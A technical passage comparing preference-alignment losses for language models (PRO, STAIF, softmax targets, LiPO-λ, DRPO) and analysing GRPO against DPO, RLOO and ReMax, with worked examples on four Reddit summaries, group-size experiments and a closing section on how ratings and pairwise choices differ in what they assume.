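Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO) also trains a policy to repeatedly pick the best remaining response. In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) derived it by extending the Bradley-Terry loss from one loser to many, and noticed afterwards that the result resembled Plackett-Luce. Liu and colleagues state that PRO and list-wise DPO are the same loss and that both ignore the values of the labels.

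This is true only of a simplified PRO. Like RRHF, the published method scores a response by its average log-probability per token and has no reference model. It also adds a fine-tuning loss on the best response, with a weight of 0.05(*K* − 1)², which rises from 0.05 for a pair to 0.8 for a list of five. The full version also makes each comparison depend on the reward model's scores, *r*:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{\exp(p_k/T_k^k)}{\sum_{i=k}^{K}\exp(p_i/T_k^i)},\qquad T_k^i=\frac{1}{r_k-r_i}\ \text{ for } i>k,\qquad T_k^k=\min_{i>k}T_k^i$$

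The numbers *T* are temperatures. Dividing by a temperature is the same as multiplying by a reward gap, so a much worse response has a low temperature and gets a stronger penalty. Song and colleagues wanted to avoid heavily penalizing a response that is only slightly worse than the one above it.

If all four summaries have an average log-probability of −1.2 and their labels serve as rewards, a loss without temperatures pushes B, C and D down by 0.25 each in the first pick, which A should win. With temperatures, the first pick pushes B down by 0.101, C by 0.119 and D by 0.147, and pushes A up by 0.653, more than the three downward pushes combined. In list-wise DPO, the upward and downward pushes always cancel, because adding the same number to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Adding the same number does change the loss when temperatures differ within a pick, so PRO's loss also depends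 on how high the log-probabilities are overall.

Liu and colleagues' proof of their claim covers list-wise DPO but not PRO. Zhou, Wang and Yu tested the two as separate baselines on a dialogue dataset in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (2024). With a 1.8-billion-parameter model, list-wise DPO had a 55.1% win rate against the dataset's preferred responses, and PRO had 37.6%. The methods are therefore not interchangeable, but this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the temperatures.

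Song and colleagues tested the parts of PRO by removing them. On lists of three responses, one of them from the model Alpaca, a separate reward model scored the full method 58.7 out of 100. The score was 58.4 without the temperatures and 59.7 without the fine-tuning loss. Removing both cut the score to 32.3, and the generated text had almost no overlap with the reference responses. Without a reference model, the ranking likelihood apparently needs some other restraint, such as the temperatures or the fine-tuning loss.

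Another test kept only the first pick, which compares the best response with all the others. The score fell only from 58.7 to 58.1, and on lists extended with a ChatGPT response it fell from 68.0 to 67.8. In lists of three, ranking the two worse responses added very little to the score.

### One winner and several unranked losers

*STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does not use the order of the losers. It trains models to follow instructions with many constraints, such as a request for an encouraging tone. A language model writes one response to the full instruction, then produces worse responses by answering versions with some constraints deleted or reversed. A separate reinforcement-learning stage handles constraints that a program can check, such as valid JSON.

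Nobody ranks the losers, so the loss consists of a single Plackett-Luce pick:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{top}}=-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{s_i^-}}$$

With one loser, this loss is the DPO loss. With more, the losers share the downward push in proportion to the exponentials of their scores. If A were the winner and the other three summaries were unranked among themselves, the coefficients would be +0.744 for A, −0.345 for B, −0.209 for C and −0.190 for D. B gets the largest downward push because the policy currently scores it highest, and the false summary D gets the smallest.

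The loss has the same form as InfoNCE, a loss from contrastive learning that gives a lower bound on how much information two variables share. Hong and colleagues argue that adding losers tightens this bound and so makes training more robust. However, the bound usually assumes that the losers are random samples unrelated to the prompt. The losers here are answers to altered versions of the same instruction, which makes them useful for training but weakens the theoretical argument.

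### What the order leaves out

Liu and colleagues use two lists of three labels to show that a ranking discards the size of the differences between responses. In one list, the labels are 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, so the responses range from excellent to useless. In the other, the labels are 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so the responses are almost equally good. Both lists have the same order, so the all-pairs loss and the Plackett-Luce likelihood treat them identically, and training would push the nearly equal responses apart as strongly as the very different ones.

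Ties cause a related problem for Plackett-Luce, which needs a complete order. When two responses have the same label, a program has to put them in an arbitrary order. The all-pairs formula skips tied pairs.

One way to keep the scores is to turn them into target probabilities. Liu and colleagues divide each label by the sum of the labels and compare the result with a softmax, which converts the implicit scores into shares that add up to one:

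$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{softmax}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\psi_k}{\sum_j\psi_j}\,\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

They associate this loss with ListNet, the ranking method from the 2007 paper that proposed the list-wise approach, and with noise-contrastive alignment, a 2024 method for language models that learns from explicit rewards. The coefficient of each response is its target share minus its current share, again in units of β. At the start of training, each of three responses has a current share of one third, and the losses behave as follows:

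| Loss | Labels 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | Labels 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +1, 0, −1 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Plackett-Luce | +0.667, +0.167, −0.833 | +0.667, +0.167, −0.833 |
| Softmax with labels as targets | +0.327, 0, −0.327 | +0.007, 0, −0.007 |

The softmax loss pushes about 50 times harder on the list with large differences. For the Reddit summaries, the targets are 42.9%, 28.6%, 23.8% and 4.8%, and the policy's current shares are 25.6%, 34.5%, 20.9% and 19.0%. The coefficients are therefore +0.173 for A, −0.060 for B, +0.029 for C and −0.142 for D. Unlike the all-pairs and Plackett-Luce losses, this one pushes B down, because B's current share is above its target.

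The loss also reaches its minimum at finite score gaps, when the shares equal the targets. For the four summaries, the loss is 1.340 and its minimum is 1.208. At the minimum, the gap between two implicit scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their labels, which is log(0.9/0.6), or 0.41, for A and B and 2.20 for A and D. If the labels are the true rewards, the ideal gaps are 0.3 and 0.8, so dividing labels by their sum overstates the differences, most of all when a label is close to zero. Targets proportional to $e^{\psi}$ would give exactly the ideal gaps.

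In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the softmax loss did clearly worse than DPO on all pairs. They explain that the softmax loss suits sparse labels, such as clicks on one or two search results, whereas sampled responses are usually all plausible and have similar labels. The choice of targets may also have contributed, but they did not test an exponential version of the targets.

### Weighting pairs by what a swap would change

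LiPO-λ uses the scores differently. It keeps the logistic loss for each pair but gives more weight to pairs whose order matters more to a ranking metric. The metric is *discounted cumulative gain* (DCG), which search engineers use to judge a list of results:

$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{G_i}{D(\tau(i))},\qquad G_i=2^{\psi_i}-1,\qquad D(\tau)=\log_2(1+\tau)$$

The *gain* $G_i$ is the value of a good response. The *discount* *D* reduces this value as the response's position in the list, τ(*i*), gets lower. A response in first place keeps its full gain, while second place keeps 63%, third 50% and fourth 43%. In web search, where relevance grades often run from 0 to 4, the gain formula makes the top grade worth 15 times as much as a grade of 1. For labels between 0 and 1, the formula has little effect, since the gain is never more than 0.09 below the label.

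The policy currently orders the summaries B, A, C, D, which gives a DCG of 1.300. The correct order gives 1.429. The difference is 0.129, and this is the weight that LiPO-λ assigns to the pair of A and B. In general, the weight of a pair is the amount by which DCG would change if the two responses swapped places in the policy's ranking:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda}=\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right),\qquad \Delta_{ij}=|G_i-G_j|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{D(\tau(i))}-\frac{1}{D(\tau(j))}\right|$$

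| Pair | Difference in gain | Difference in 1/discount | Weight | Weight × DPO coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.350 | 0.369 | 0.129 | 0.074 |
| A and C | 0.452 | 0.131 | 0.059 | 0.027 |
| A and D | 0.794 | 0.200 | 0.159 | 0.068 |
| B and C | 0.102 | 0.500 | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| B and D | 0.444 | 0.569 | 0.253 | 0.090 |
| C and D | 0.342 | 0.069 | 0.024 | 0.011 |

The table uses logarithms to base 2. Natural logarithms would multiply every weight by 1.44 and leave the proportions unchanged.

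A pair gets a large weight if its labels differ a lot and one of the responses is near the top of the policy's ranking. B and D have the largest weight because B is in first place and a swap would put the false summary there. C and D have the smallest weight because they are in third and fourth place, even though their gains differ almost as much as those of A and B. The weight doesn't depend on whether the policy has the pair in the right order. The logistic loss does, but even after the weight is multiplied by the loss's coefficient, the correctly ordered pair of B and D contributes more than the reversed pair of A and B.

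The weights change as the policy changes. If C's implicit score rose to 0.6, C would move into first place and push A and B into second and third, so the weight of the pair A and B would fall from 0.129 to 0.046. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on search ranking which found that using the model's current order makes training smoother than using the fixed order of the labels. But at the start of training all implicit scores are zero, so the program has to break ties to get an order.

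Responses with tied labels have equal gains, so their pair has a weight of zero. If the policy ranks the two lists of three labels in the same way, the weights in the first list are about 40 to 60 times those in the second. Label values matter even for a list of two, where LiPO-λ is DPO with each pair weighted by the difference in gain.

### The same summaries under five losses

The coefficients below are in units of β. The comparison concerns their signs and relative sizes, because developers can compensate for their overall size with the learning rate.

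| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +1.450 | +0.157 | −0.353 | −1.255 |
| Plackett-Luce | +0.744 | +0.191 | −0.016 | −0.919 |
| A against unranked losers | +0.744 | −0.345 | −0.209 | −0.190 |
| Softmax with labels as targets | +0.173 | −0.060 | +0.029 | −0.142 |
| LiPO-λ | +0.169 | +0.034 | −0.035 | −0.169 |

All five losses push A up more than B, so they all act to correct the policy's error. Some raise B and others lower it. The softmax loss raises A and C and lowers B and D, as DRO did when it used the labels as rewards. Both methods compare how far the policy has moved each response with how far the response should move given its score.

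LiPO-λ also uses the labels, but it still pushes B up. It uses them to weight each pair, whereas the softmax loss uses them as targets. Like DPO with one recorded choice per pair, LiPO-λ has no stopping point. It would keep separating B from C indefinitely, only more slowly than B from D. The all-pairs and Plackett-Luce losses have no stopping point either. In practice, developers end training long before this has its full effect, and the weights then determine which gaps have grown most.

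These differences don't directly determine how good the summaries are. Liu and colleagues found that LiPO-λ outperformed DPO on all pairs, and that the softmax loss did worse than both, even though it has the most sensible stopping point of the five.

### Training on the metric itself

LiPO-λ weights a familiar loss by a ranking metric. Zhou and colleagues' Direct Ranking Preference Optimization (DRPO) uses a version of the metric as the loss. It starts from NDCG, which is DCG divided by the highest DCG the list allows, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The policy's ranking of the four summaries has an NDCG of 0.910.

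NDCG changes only when two responses swap places. If A's implicit score rises from 0.2 to 0.45, the order stays the same and NDCG stays at 0.910. When A's score passes 0.5, NDCG jumps to 1. The gradient of NDCG is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so training would get no signal from it.

Zhou and colleagues solve this with a sorting network, which despite its name has nothing to do with neural networks. It is a fixed sequence of comparisons between neighbours. For four responses, the network first compares positions 1 and 2 and positions 3 and 4, then positions 2 and 3, and repeats both steps. An ordinary network swaps two neighbours completely or not at all. DRPO instead swaps them partially, by an amount that depends smoothly on the difference between their scores:

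$$\begin{pmatrix}1-h & h\\ h & 1-h\end{pmatrix},\qquad h=h(s_{j+1}-s_j)$$

Here *h* rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the scores are equal. For A followed by B, the difference is 0.3, and with the curve's steepness set to 1, *h* is 0.79. First place is then a mixture of 79% B and 21% A, so its label is 0.66 instead of B's 0.6. As A's score approaches B's, the mixture shifts toward equal parts and the label gradually rises.

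Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a table of how much each response occupies each position. The program uses this table to compute an average label for each position, puts these labels into the NDCG formula, and adjusts the policy to increase the result. Each response's coefficient can depend on the scores and labels of the whole list.

DRPO also replaces the implicit score. Its score is the average log-probability per token plus a term that depends on the response's correct rank:

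$$s(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\tau\,q(y)-\beta\,V_{q(y)}$$

In this formula τ is a positive constant, *q*(*y*) is the correct rank, counting from 0 for the best response, and β is a separate setting that controls the last term. $V_{q(y)}$ is a running average of the log-probabilities of responses at this rank. To require larger gaps between responses that are further apart in the ranking, the term τ*q*(*y*) adds more to the scores of worse responses. The best response therefore has to beat the second by at least an extra τ and the fourth by at least an extra 3τ, apart from the adjustment for the running averages.

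The new score and the new loss each raised win rates in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. This makes comparisons with LiPO-λ harder to interpret, because they ran it with the implicit score. The extra computation is small, since all the ranking losses they timed took between 0.25 and 0.33 seconds for 256 samples with lists of up to eight responses.

NDCG may not be the right target. Its logarithmic discount comes from search, where users look most at the top results. Zhou and colleagues also tried discounting by the rank, its square and its square root. The win rates for the four discounts, as judged by GPT-4, ranged from 40.4% to 43.4%, with error margins of four to five points, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the logarithm.

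The paper's main argument for NDCG is that it rose together with win rate across successive checkpoints of two models trained with DRPO. But DRPO training directly raises NDCG and also improves the responses, so NDCG and win rate would be correlated even if another ranking measure tracked response quality better.

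## Is GRPO a point-wise, pair-wise or list-wise method?

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains on responses one at a time, but it sets each response's coefficient by comparing its reward with those of a whole group. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, the update looks much like DPO's. Researchers have therefore placed GRPO in all three families. The answer affects how many responses a developer should sample for each prompt.

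### From rewards to advantages

Shao and colleagues designed GRPO to do without PPO's critic, which is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with a simple average. The program samples *G* responses to a prompt from the current policy, scores them, subtracts the group's average reward μ from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\mathrm{sd}},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j,\qquad \mathrm{sd}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

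Every token of response *i* gets the same advantage, and GRPO then maximises PPO's clipped objective. In a version with a reward for each reasoning step, GRPO normalises all the step rewards in the group together. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones.

For the four Reddit summaries, the average reward is 0.525 and the standard deviation is 0.286. The advantages are +1.31 for A, +0.26 for B, −0.09 for C and −1.49 for D. Some programs compute the standard deviation with *G* − 1 instead of *G*, which would bring the advantages slightly closer to zero.

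GRPO also takes the penalty for diverging from the reference model out of the reward and adds it to the loss as a separate term for each token. In the earlier example, PPO subtracted the penalty from the reward, which was enough to turn B's coefficient negative. Suppose B has 20 tokens that contribute equally to its log-ratio of 5. Each token is then about 1.28 times as likely as under the reference model. With a β of 0.1, GRPO's penalty lowers the coefficient of B's tokens only from +0.26 to +0.24, so GRPO still makes B more likely.

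Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 give advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, and so do rewards of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Like the all-pairs loss, GRPO would treat the two lists the same way, even if the small differences in the second were only noise in the reward model.

### Two other ways to drop the critic

ReMax generates one extra response greedily, always picking the most probable next token. It uses the reward of this response as the baseline for the sampled one. If greedy decoding produces summary C, the baseline is 0.5, whichever summaries the policy samples.

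Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) builds on REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Like GRPO, it samples a group of responses, but the baseline $b_i$ for each response is the average reward of the others. A's baseline is 0.4, the average of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, so A's coefficient is +0.5. Because a response's own reward doesn't affect its baseline, subtracting the baseline reduces noise without changing the average update.

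| | Reward | ReMax, if C is the greedy response | Leave-one-out | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.40 | +0.50 | +1.31 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.26 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.57 | −1.49 |

The last two columns are proportional. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the short proof. The group average combines a response's own reward with the average of the others, $\mu=\frac{1}{G}\big(r_i+(G-1)\,b_i\big)$, and therefore

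$$r_i-\mu=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i)$$

For a given group size, the factor (*G* − 1)/*G* is a constant that the learning rate can absorb. Apart from this constant, GRPO's advantages differ from those of leave-one-out REINFORCE only in being divided by the standard deviation.

### Why the survey changed its classification

The first version of Gao and colleagues' survey listed both GRPO and ReMax as point-wise methods, because both are versions of PPO without a critic. The main text of later versions still calls ReMax point-wise but calls GRPO list-wise. An appendix explains that the classification depends on whether one looks at the gradient coefficient or the loss. ReMax is pair-wise by its gradient coefficient, which requires the reward of a second response, and GRPO is list-wise because its coefficient requires the rewards of a whole group. Both are point-wise by the loss, which treats each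 response separately once the advantages are computed. Gao and colleagues say they left these complications out of the main text to keep it readable.

Under this compromise, ReMax is classified by its loss and GRPO by its coefficient. Their general rule is to classify methods by the coefficient, which would make ReMax pair-wise. It would be an unusual pair-wise method, because the greedy response only supplies a baseline and training doesn't directly raise or lower its probability.

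The point-wise description does fit how GRPO is implemented. GRPO's advantages depend only on rewards, so after each round of sampling, a program can compute the advantages of 64 responses once, store them, and train on the responses in separate batches. DPO can't separate a pair this way because the coefficient in its gradient depends on the current probabilities of both responses and changes after every update.

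### GRPO as a sum of pairs

The case for calling GRPO pair-wise starts from the fact that a response's distance from the group average is also its average distance from each member of the group. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of response *i* (averaged over its tokens, in the original GRPO). Without the division by the standard deviation, and before clipping or a penalty, the update for one prompt is

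$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}(r_i-\mu)\,g_i=\frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(g_i-g_j)$$

Each pair on the right pushes the better response up and the worse one down by the same amount, proportional to the gap between their rewards. For B, the gaps are −0.3 with A, +0.1 with C and +0.5 with D. They add up to 0.3, and dividing by four gives 0.075, which is how far B's reward is above the average.

The formula becomes simpler when a program marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). Suppose a group has *m* right answers and *n* wrong ones, so *G* = *m* + *n*. The average reward is *m*/*G* and the standard deviation is √(*mn*)/*G*. A right answer has an advantage of

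$$\frac{1-m/G}{\sqrt{mn}/G}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{mn}}=\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}$$

and a wrong one has an advantage of −√(*m*/*n*). If $\bar g^+$ and $\bar g^-$ are the average gradients of the right and wrong answers, the update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\left(m\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}\;\bar g^+-n\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\;\bar g^-\right)=\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{G}\,\big(\bar g^+-\bar g^-\big)$$

The factor in front is the standard deviation itself. For a group of eight:

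| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Factor √(*mn*)/*G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If only one of eight answers is right, it gets a large positive advantage because it must offset the negative advantages of the seven wrong ones. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the prompt contributes nothing.

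DPO's update also contains the gradient of a better response minus that of a worse one. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states as a theorem that GRPO and DPO are equivalent up to positive weights on the pairs. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar form that includes clipping, which is easy to include because the upper limit affects only right answers and the lower limit only wrong ones.

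GRPO and DPO are not fully equivalent, however, because they weight pairs differently, and the weights affect the policy that training produces. DPO gives a pair less weight as the margin between its implicit scores grows. GRPO's weights depend instead on how many sampled answers were right, and fall to zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails. GRPO also samples new pairs as the policy changes, whereas DPO usually reuses stored ones.

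Liu and colleagues called LiPO-λ list-wise because each pair's weight depends on the whole list. By this criterion, GRPO is also list-wise, since it divides the reward gap between A and B by a standard deviation that also depends on C and D. Leave-one-out REINFORCE isn't, because its term for A and B uses only their two rewards. It is closer to DPO summed over all the pairs in a list.

With a group of two, GRPO uses only the information about which response is better, which is the same information a pairwise preference label contains. For A and B, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages for A and D would also be +1 and −1.

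### Two responses instead of sixteen

In *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied the pair-wise reading literally and trained models with groups of two responses. They argue that GRPO works mainly by contrasting right answers with wrong ones, for which two responses can be enough. The usual view is that a group has to be large to give an accurate baseline, and that two responses give a very poor one.

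They also explain why the contrast should reduce noise. The same model writes the right and wrong answers to the same prompt, so their gradients have much in common, and subtracting one from the other cancels part of the shared noise. How much this helps depends on the correlation between the gradients. If both are equally noisy, the correlation must be above 0.5 for their difference to be less noisy than the right answer's gradient alone.

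The main experiments used two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Wu and colleagues trained all three on about 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. They also trained the Qwen models on a set of the same size from DAPO-Math. Every run made ten passes through the data, so runs with groups of two used 150,000 responses in total and runs with groups of 16 used 1.2 million. The table shows accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts at each problem.

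| Model and training data | Before training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Hours, groups of 2 | Hours, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 | 17.7 |

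Wu and colleagues report that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance in 21% of the training time. That percentage slightly overstates how well the small groups did, because it includes what the models could do before training. Groups of two kept about 94% of the improvement in average accuracy overall and 85% for the distilled model. Groups of 16 were more accurate in 19 of the 25 comparisons on single benchmarks, usually by a small margin.

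This is still remarkable for an eighth of the responses, and Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern on geometry problems with images and on programming tasks. But the runs differed in more than group size. To keep 512 responses in every batch, Wu and colleagues used 256 prompts per batch in the small-group runs instead of 32. This meant fewer updates, and they raised the learning rate eightfold to compensate.

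### Prompts the policy rarely solves

The model learns from a group of two answers only if one is right and the other is wrong. If the policy has a success rate *p*, the probability of this is 2*p*(1 − *p*). For a group of *G* answers, the probability of having both right and wrong answers is 1 − *p*ᴳ − (1 − *p*)ᴳ.

| Success rate | One group of 2 | One group of 16 | At least one mixed pair in eight groups of 2 |
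|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | More than 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 18% | 81% | 80% |
| 1% | 2% | 15% | 15% |

Wu and colleagues answer this concern by assuming the same total number of responses. Eight visits to a hard prompt with two attempts each are as likely to produce a right answer as one visit with 16 attempts, and more likely if the policy improves between visits. The last column supports their argument, even though training needs both a right and a wrong answer in the same group.

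But their experiments don't meet this condition. Both group sizes made ten passes through the data, so the runs with groups of two made only an eighth as many attempts as those with groups of 16. If the success rate on a problem stayed at 1%, the chance of getting at least one group with both a success and a failure in ten passes would be 18% with groups of two and 80% with groups of 16. Most of the time saved therefore comes with less exploration of hard problems.

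One remedy, used by DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, is to sample again whenever a group's answers are all right or all wrong. In a longer run on MATH, groups of two with resampling outperformed groups of 16 without it, and took less time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends groups of two for success rates between 30% and 70%, where 42% to 50% of pairs have one right and one wrong answer. It recommends larger groups for harder problems.

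Unanimous groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick took the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B on 215,608 problems from the Big-Math dataset, with 64 attempts at each, and calculated that 59% of groups of four, 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would give no signal. About 11% of the problems were always solved or never solved in the recorded attempts, so drawing larger groups from those attempts wouldn't help. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) also addresses this waste, noting that a fixed group of eight can be too small for a hard question and larger than necessary for an easy one.

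In other experiments, larger groups worked better, with diminishing returns. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on seven-billion-parameter models. For the same number of unique samples, groups of 32 reached the lowest test loss. When the compute used to generate the responses was also counted, the best group size increased with the compute available. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), the training objective of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fluctuated less as the group grew from two to eight.

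*Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a steeper gain at first. Average accuracy on four search benchmarks was 28.6% with groups of two, 32.4% with four, 34.2% with eight and 34.9% with 16. All runs had the same number of training steps, so those with larger groups also used more responses. The paper's method contrasts positions within the responses, unlike GRPO, so these results are only indirect evidence about GRPO.

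### What the division changes

Group size also affects how much weight GRPO gives to hard prompts. In a group of two, the factor √(*mn*)/*G* is 0.5 when the answers differ and zero otherwise, so it averages *p*(1 − *p*). In a very large group, it is close to √(*p*(1 − *p*)). In groups of two, a prompt with a 10% success rate therefore gets 36% as much weight as one with a 50% success rate (0.09 against 0.25), but in very large groups it gets 60% as much (0.30 against 0.50).

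GRPO would also give the smaller weight on average, apart from a constant, if it did not divide by the standard deviation. Using groups of two therefore removes most of the division's effect. Wu and colleagues derive the same difference and regard the scaling as a design choice whose benefit is still an open question.

In the large-group limit, training without the division maximises the average success rate, *p*, while training with it maximises the average of 2 arcsin √*p*, which rises more steeply near zero and one. With the division, an improvement from 5% to 6% therefore counts more than twice as much as one from 50% to 51%. The variant Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") drops the division to remove this emphasis on very hard and very easy prompts.

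Whether the emphasis is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, with groups of eight and starting success rates taken from Big-Math. The average success rate on the initially hardest quarter of prompts reached 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. A version with DAPO's resampling learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation replaced the language model with a separate adjustable number for each prompt, so learning one problem could not affect another.

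Real language models don't seem to do worse on hard prompts in the same way. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, for *k* from 1 to 256. Averaged over *k*, Dr. GRPO led GRPO by 0.5, 0.8 and 4.2 points in three comparisons. In the second, where GRPO solved only about 10% of the problems on the first attempt, the two methods tied at 46.7% with 256 attempts. Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss treats response length, so removing the standard deviation may not be the only cause of these leads.

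### GRPO and online rejection sampling

The pairwise formula also helps to interpret GRPO's lead over online rejection sampling in the DeepSeekMath experiments. Shao and colleagues partly credit GRPO's penalty on wrong answers, but rejection sampling penalises them too, indirectly. If $\bar g^+$ and $\bar g^-$ now cover every possible answer, giving each right answer a coefficient of 1 produces the average update

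$$p\,\bar g^+=p(1-p)\,\big(\bar g^+-\bar g^-\big)$$

This is the average update of leave-one-out REINFORCE with right-or-wrong rewards. In a real batch, rejection sampling is noisier because it raises the probability of every right answer, even when every answer in the group is right. GRPO's lead could therefore come from lower noise, its weighting of prompts, or its penalty for moving away from the reference model, as well as from its reward model, which Shao and colleagues trained on labels from the rule.

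Shao and colleagues also found that GRPO training improved their seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy when the final answer was decided by a majority vote among several attempts, but did not increase the share of problems it solved at least once. They concluded that GRPO had mostly made the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce. One would expect this from the formula when rewards are right-or-wrong, since a problem contributes nothing until the policy samples a right answer to it.

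## What does each family assume about its data?

People and reward models judge less consistently than a program that checks answers to mathematics problems, so a method that learns from their judgements has to assume something about what those judgements mean. Point-wise methods assume that a score has the same meaning wherever it appears. Pair-wise methods need only choices between two responses to the same prompt, but most assume that a single score for each response can explain all the choices. List-wise methods that learn from rankings rely on the whole order, and those that use the Plackett-Luce model also assume that adding a response to a list doesn't change the odds between the others.

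### Does a score mean the same thing everywhere?

Suppose two people rate summaries of the Reddit post out of seven. Both think summary A is slightly better than summary B, but the strict rater would give them 5 and 4, and the generous rater would give them 7 and 6. If the strict rater scores only A and the generous rater scores only B, A gets 5 and B gets 6. Rejection sampling with a pass mark of 5.5 would then train on B and discard A.

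Raters use rating scales differently. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* lists inconsistent use of scales and a tendency to avoid extreme scores among the known weaknesses of ratings. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had both people and GPT-3.5 rate about 4,000 responses from 1 to 7. People often gave a 7, while GPT-3.5 did so less than 5% of the time and mostly chose 5 or 6. One person's rating differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on average. About 80% of the responses scored above 4, so a one-point difference covers much of the range that raters used.

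Point-wise methods depend on the scale of the scores to different degrees. KTO needs a consistent threshold between good and bad, and rejection sampling needs one for its pass mark. PPO and DRO learn a separate baseline for each prompt, so adding a point to every response to one prompt does no harm. They still need a one-point gap to mean the same on every prompt, because the gap determines how far the policy moves. QRPO doesn't need equal gaps either, because it uses quantiles, which depend only on the order of the scores for one prompt.

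Reward models can have the same problem. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained some reward models to predict ratings from 0 to 4 and others to predict choices. The models trained on ratings usually give scores within that range, so a 4 means "perfectly helpful" whatever the prompt. Their best model, trained on choices in its last stage, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a benchmark, and these were meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. A developer can use either kind to pick the best of ten responses, but needs one trained on ratings to discard every response below a fixed score.

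*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that reward models trained on comparisons between responses to different prompts did better than those trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, especially when the responses to each prompt were much alike. However, these experiments used a reward model instead of human judges, so all the scores were already on one scale. People may find it much harder to compare responses to different prompts, such as summaries of two different posts.

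### Can one score per response explain the choices?

Pairwise choices avoid the problem of strict and generous raters because the same person judges both responses. But the Bradley-Terry model explains choices by giving each response a score, and some sets of choices can't be explained this way.

Suppose three readers rank summaries A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each reader is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, which social choice theorists call Condorcet's paradox.

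Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C imply odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, so A should beat C 80% of the time. Here it does so only 33% of the time. The best-fitting scores for these choices are equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would if the readers had no preferences.

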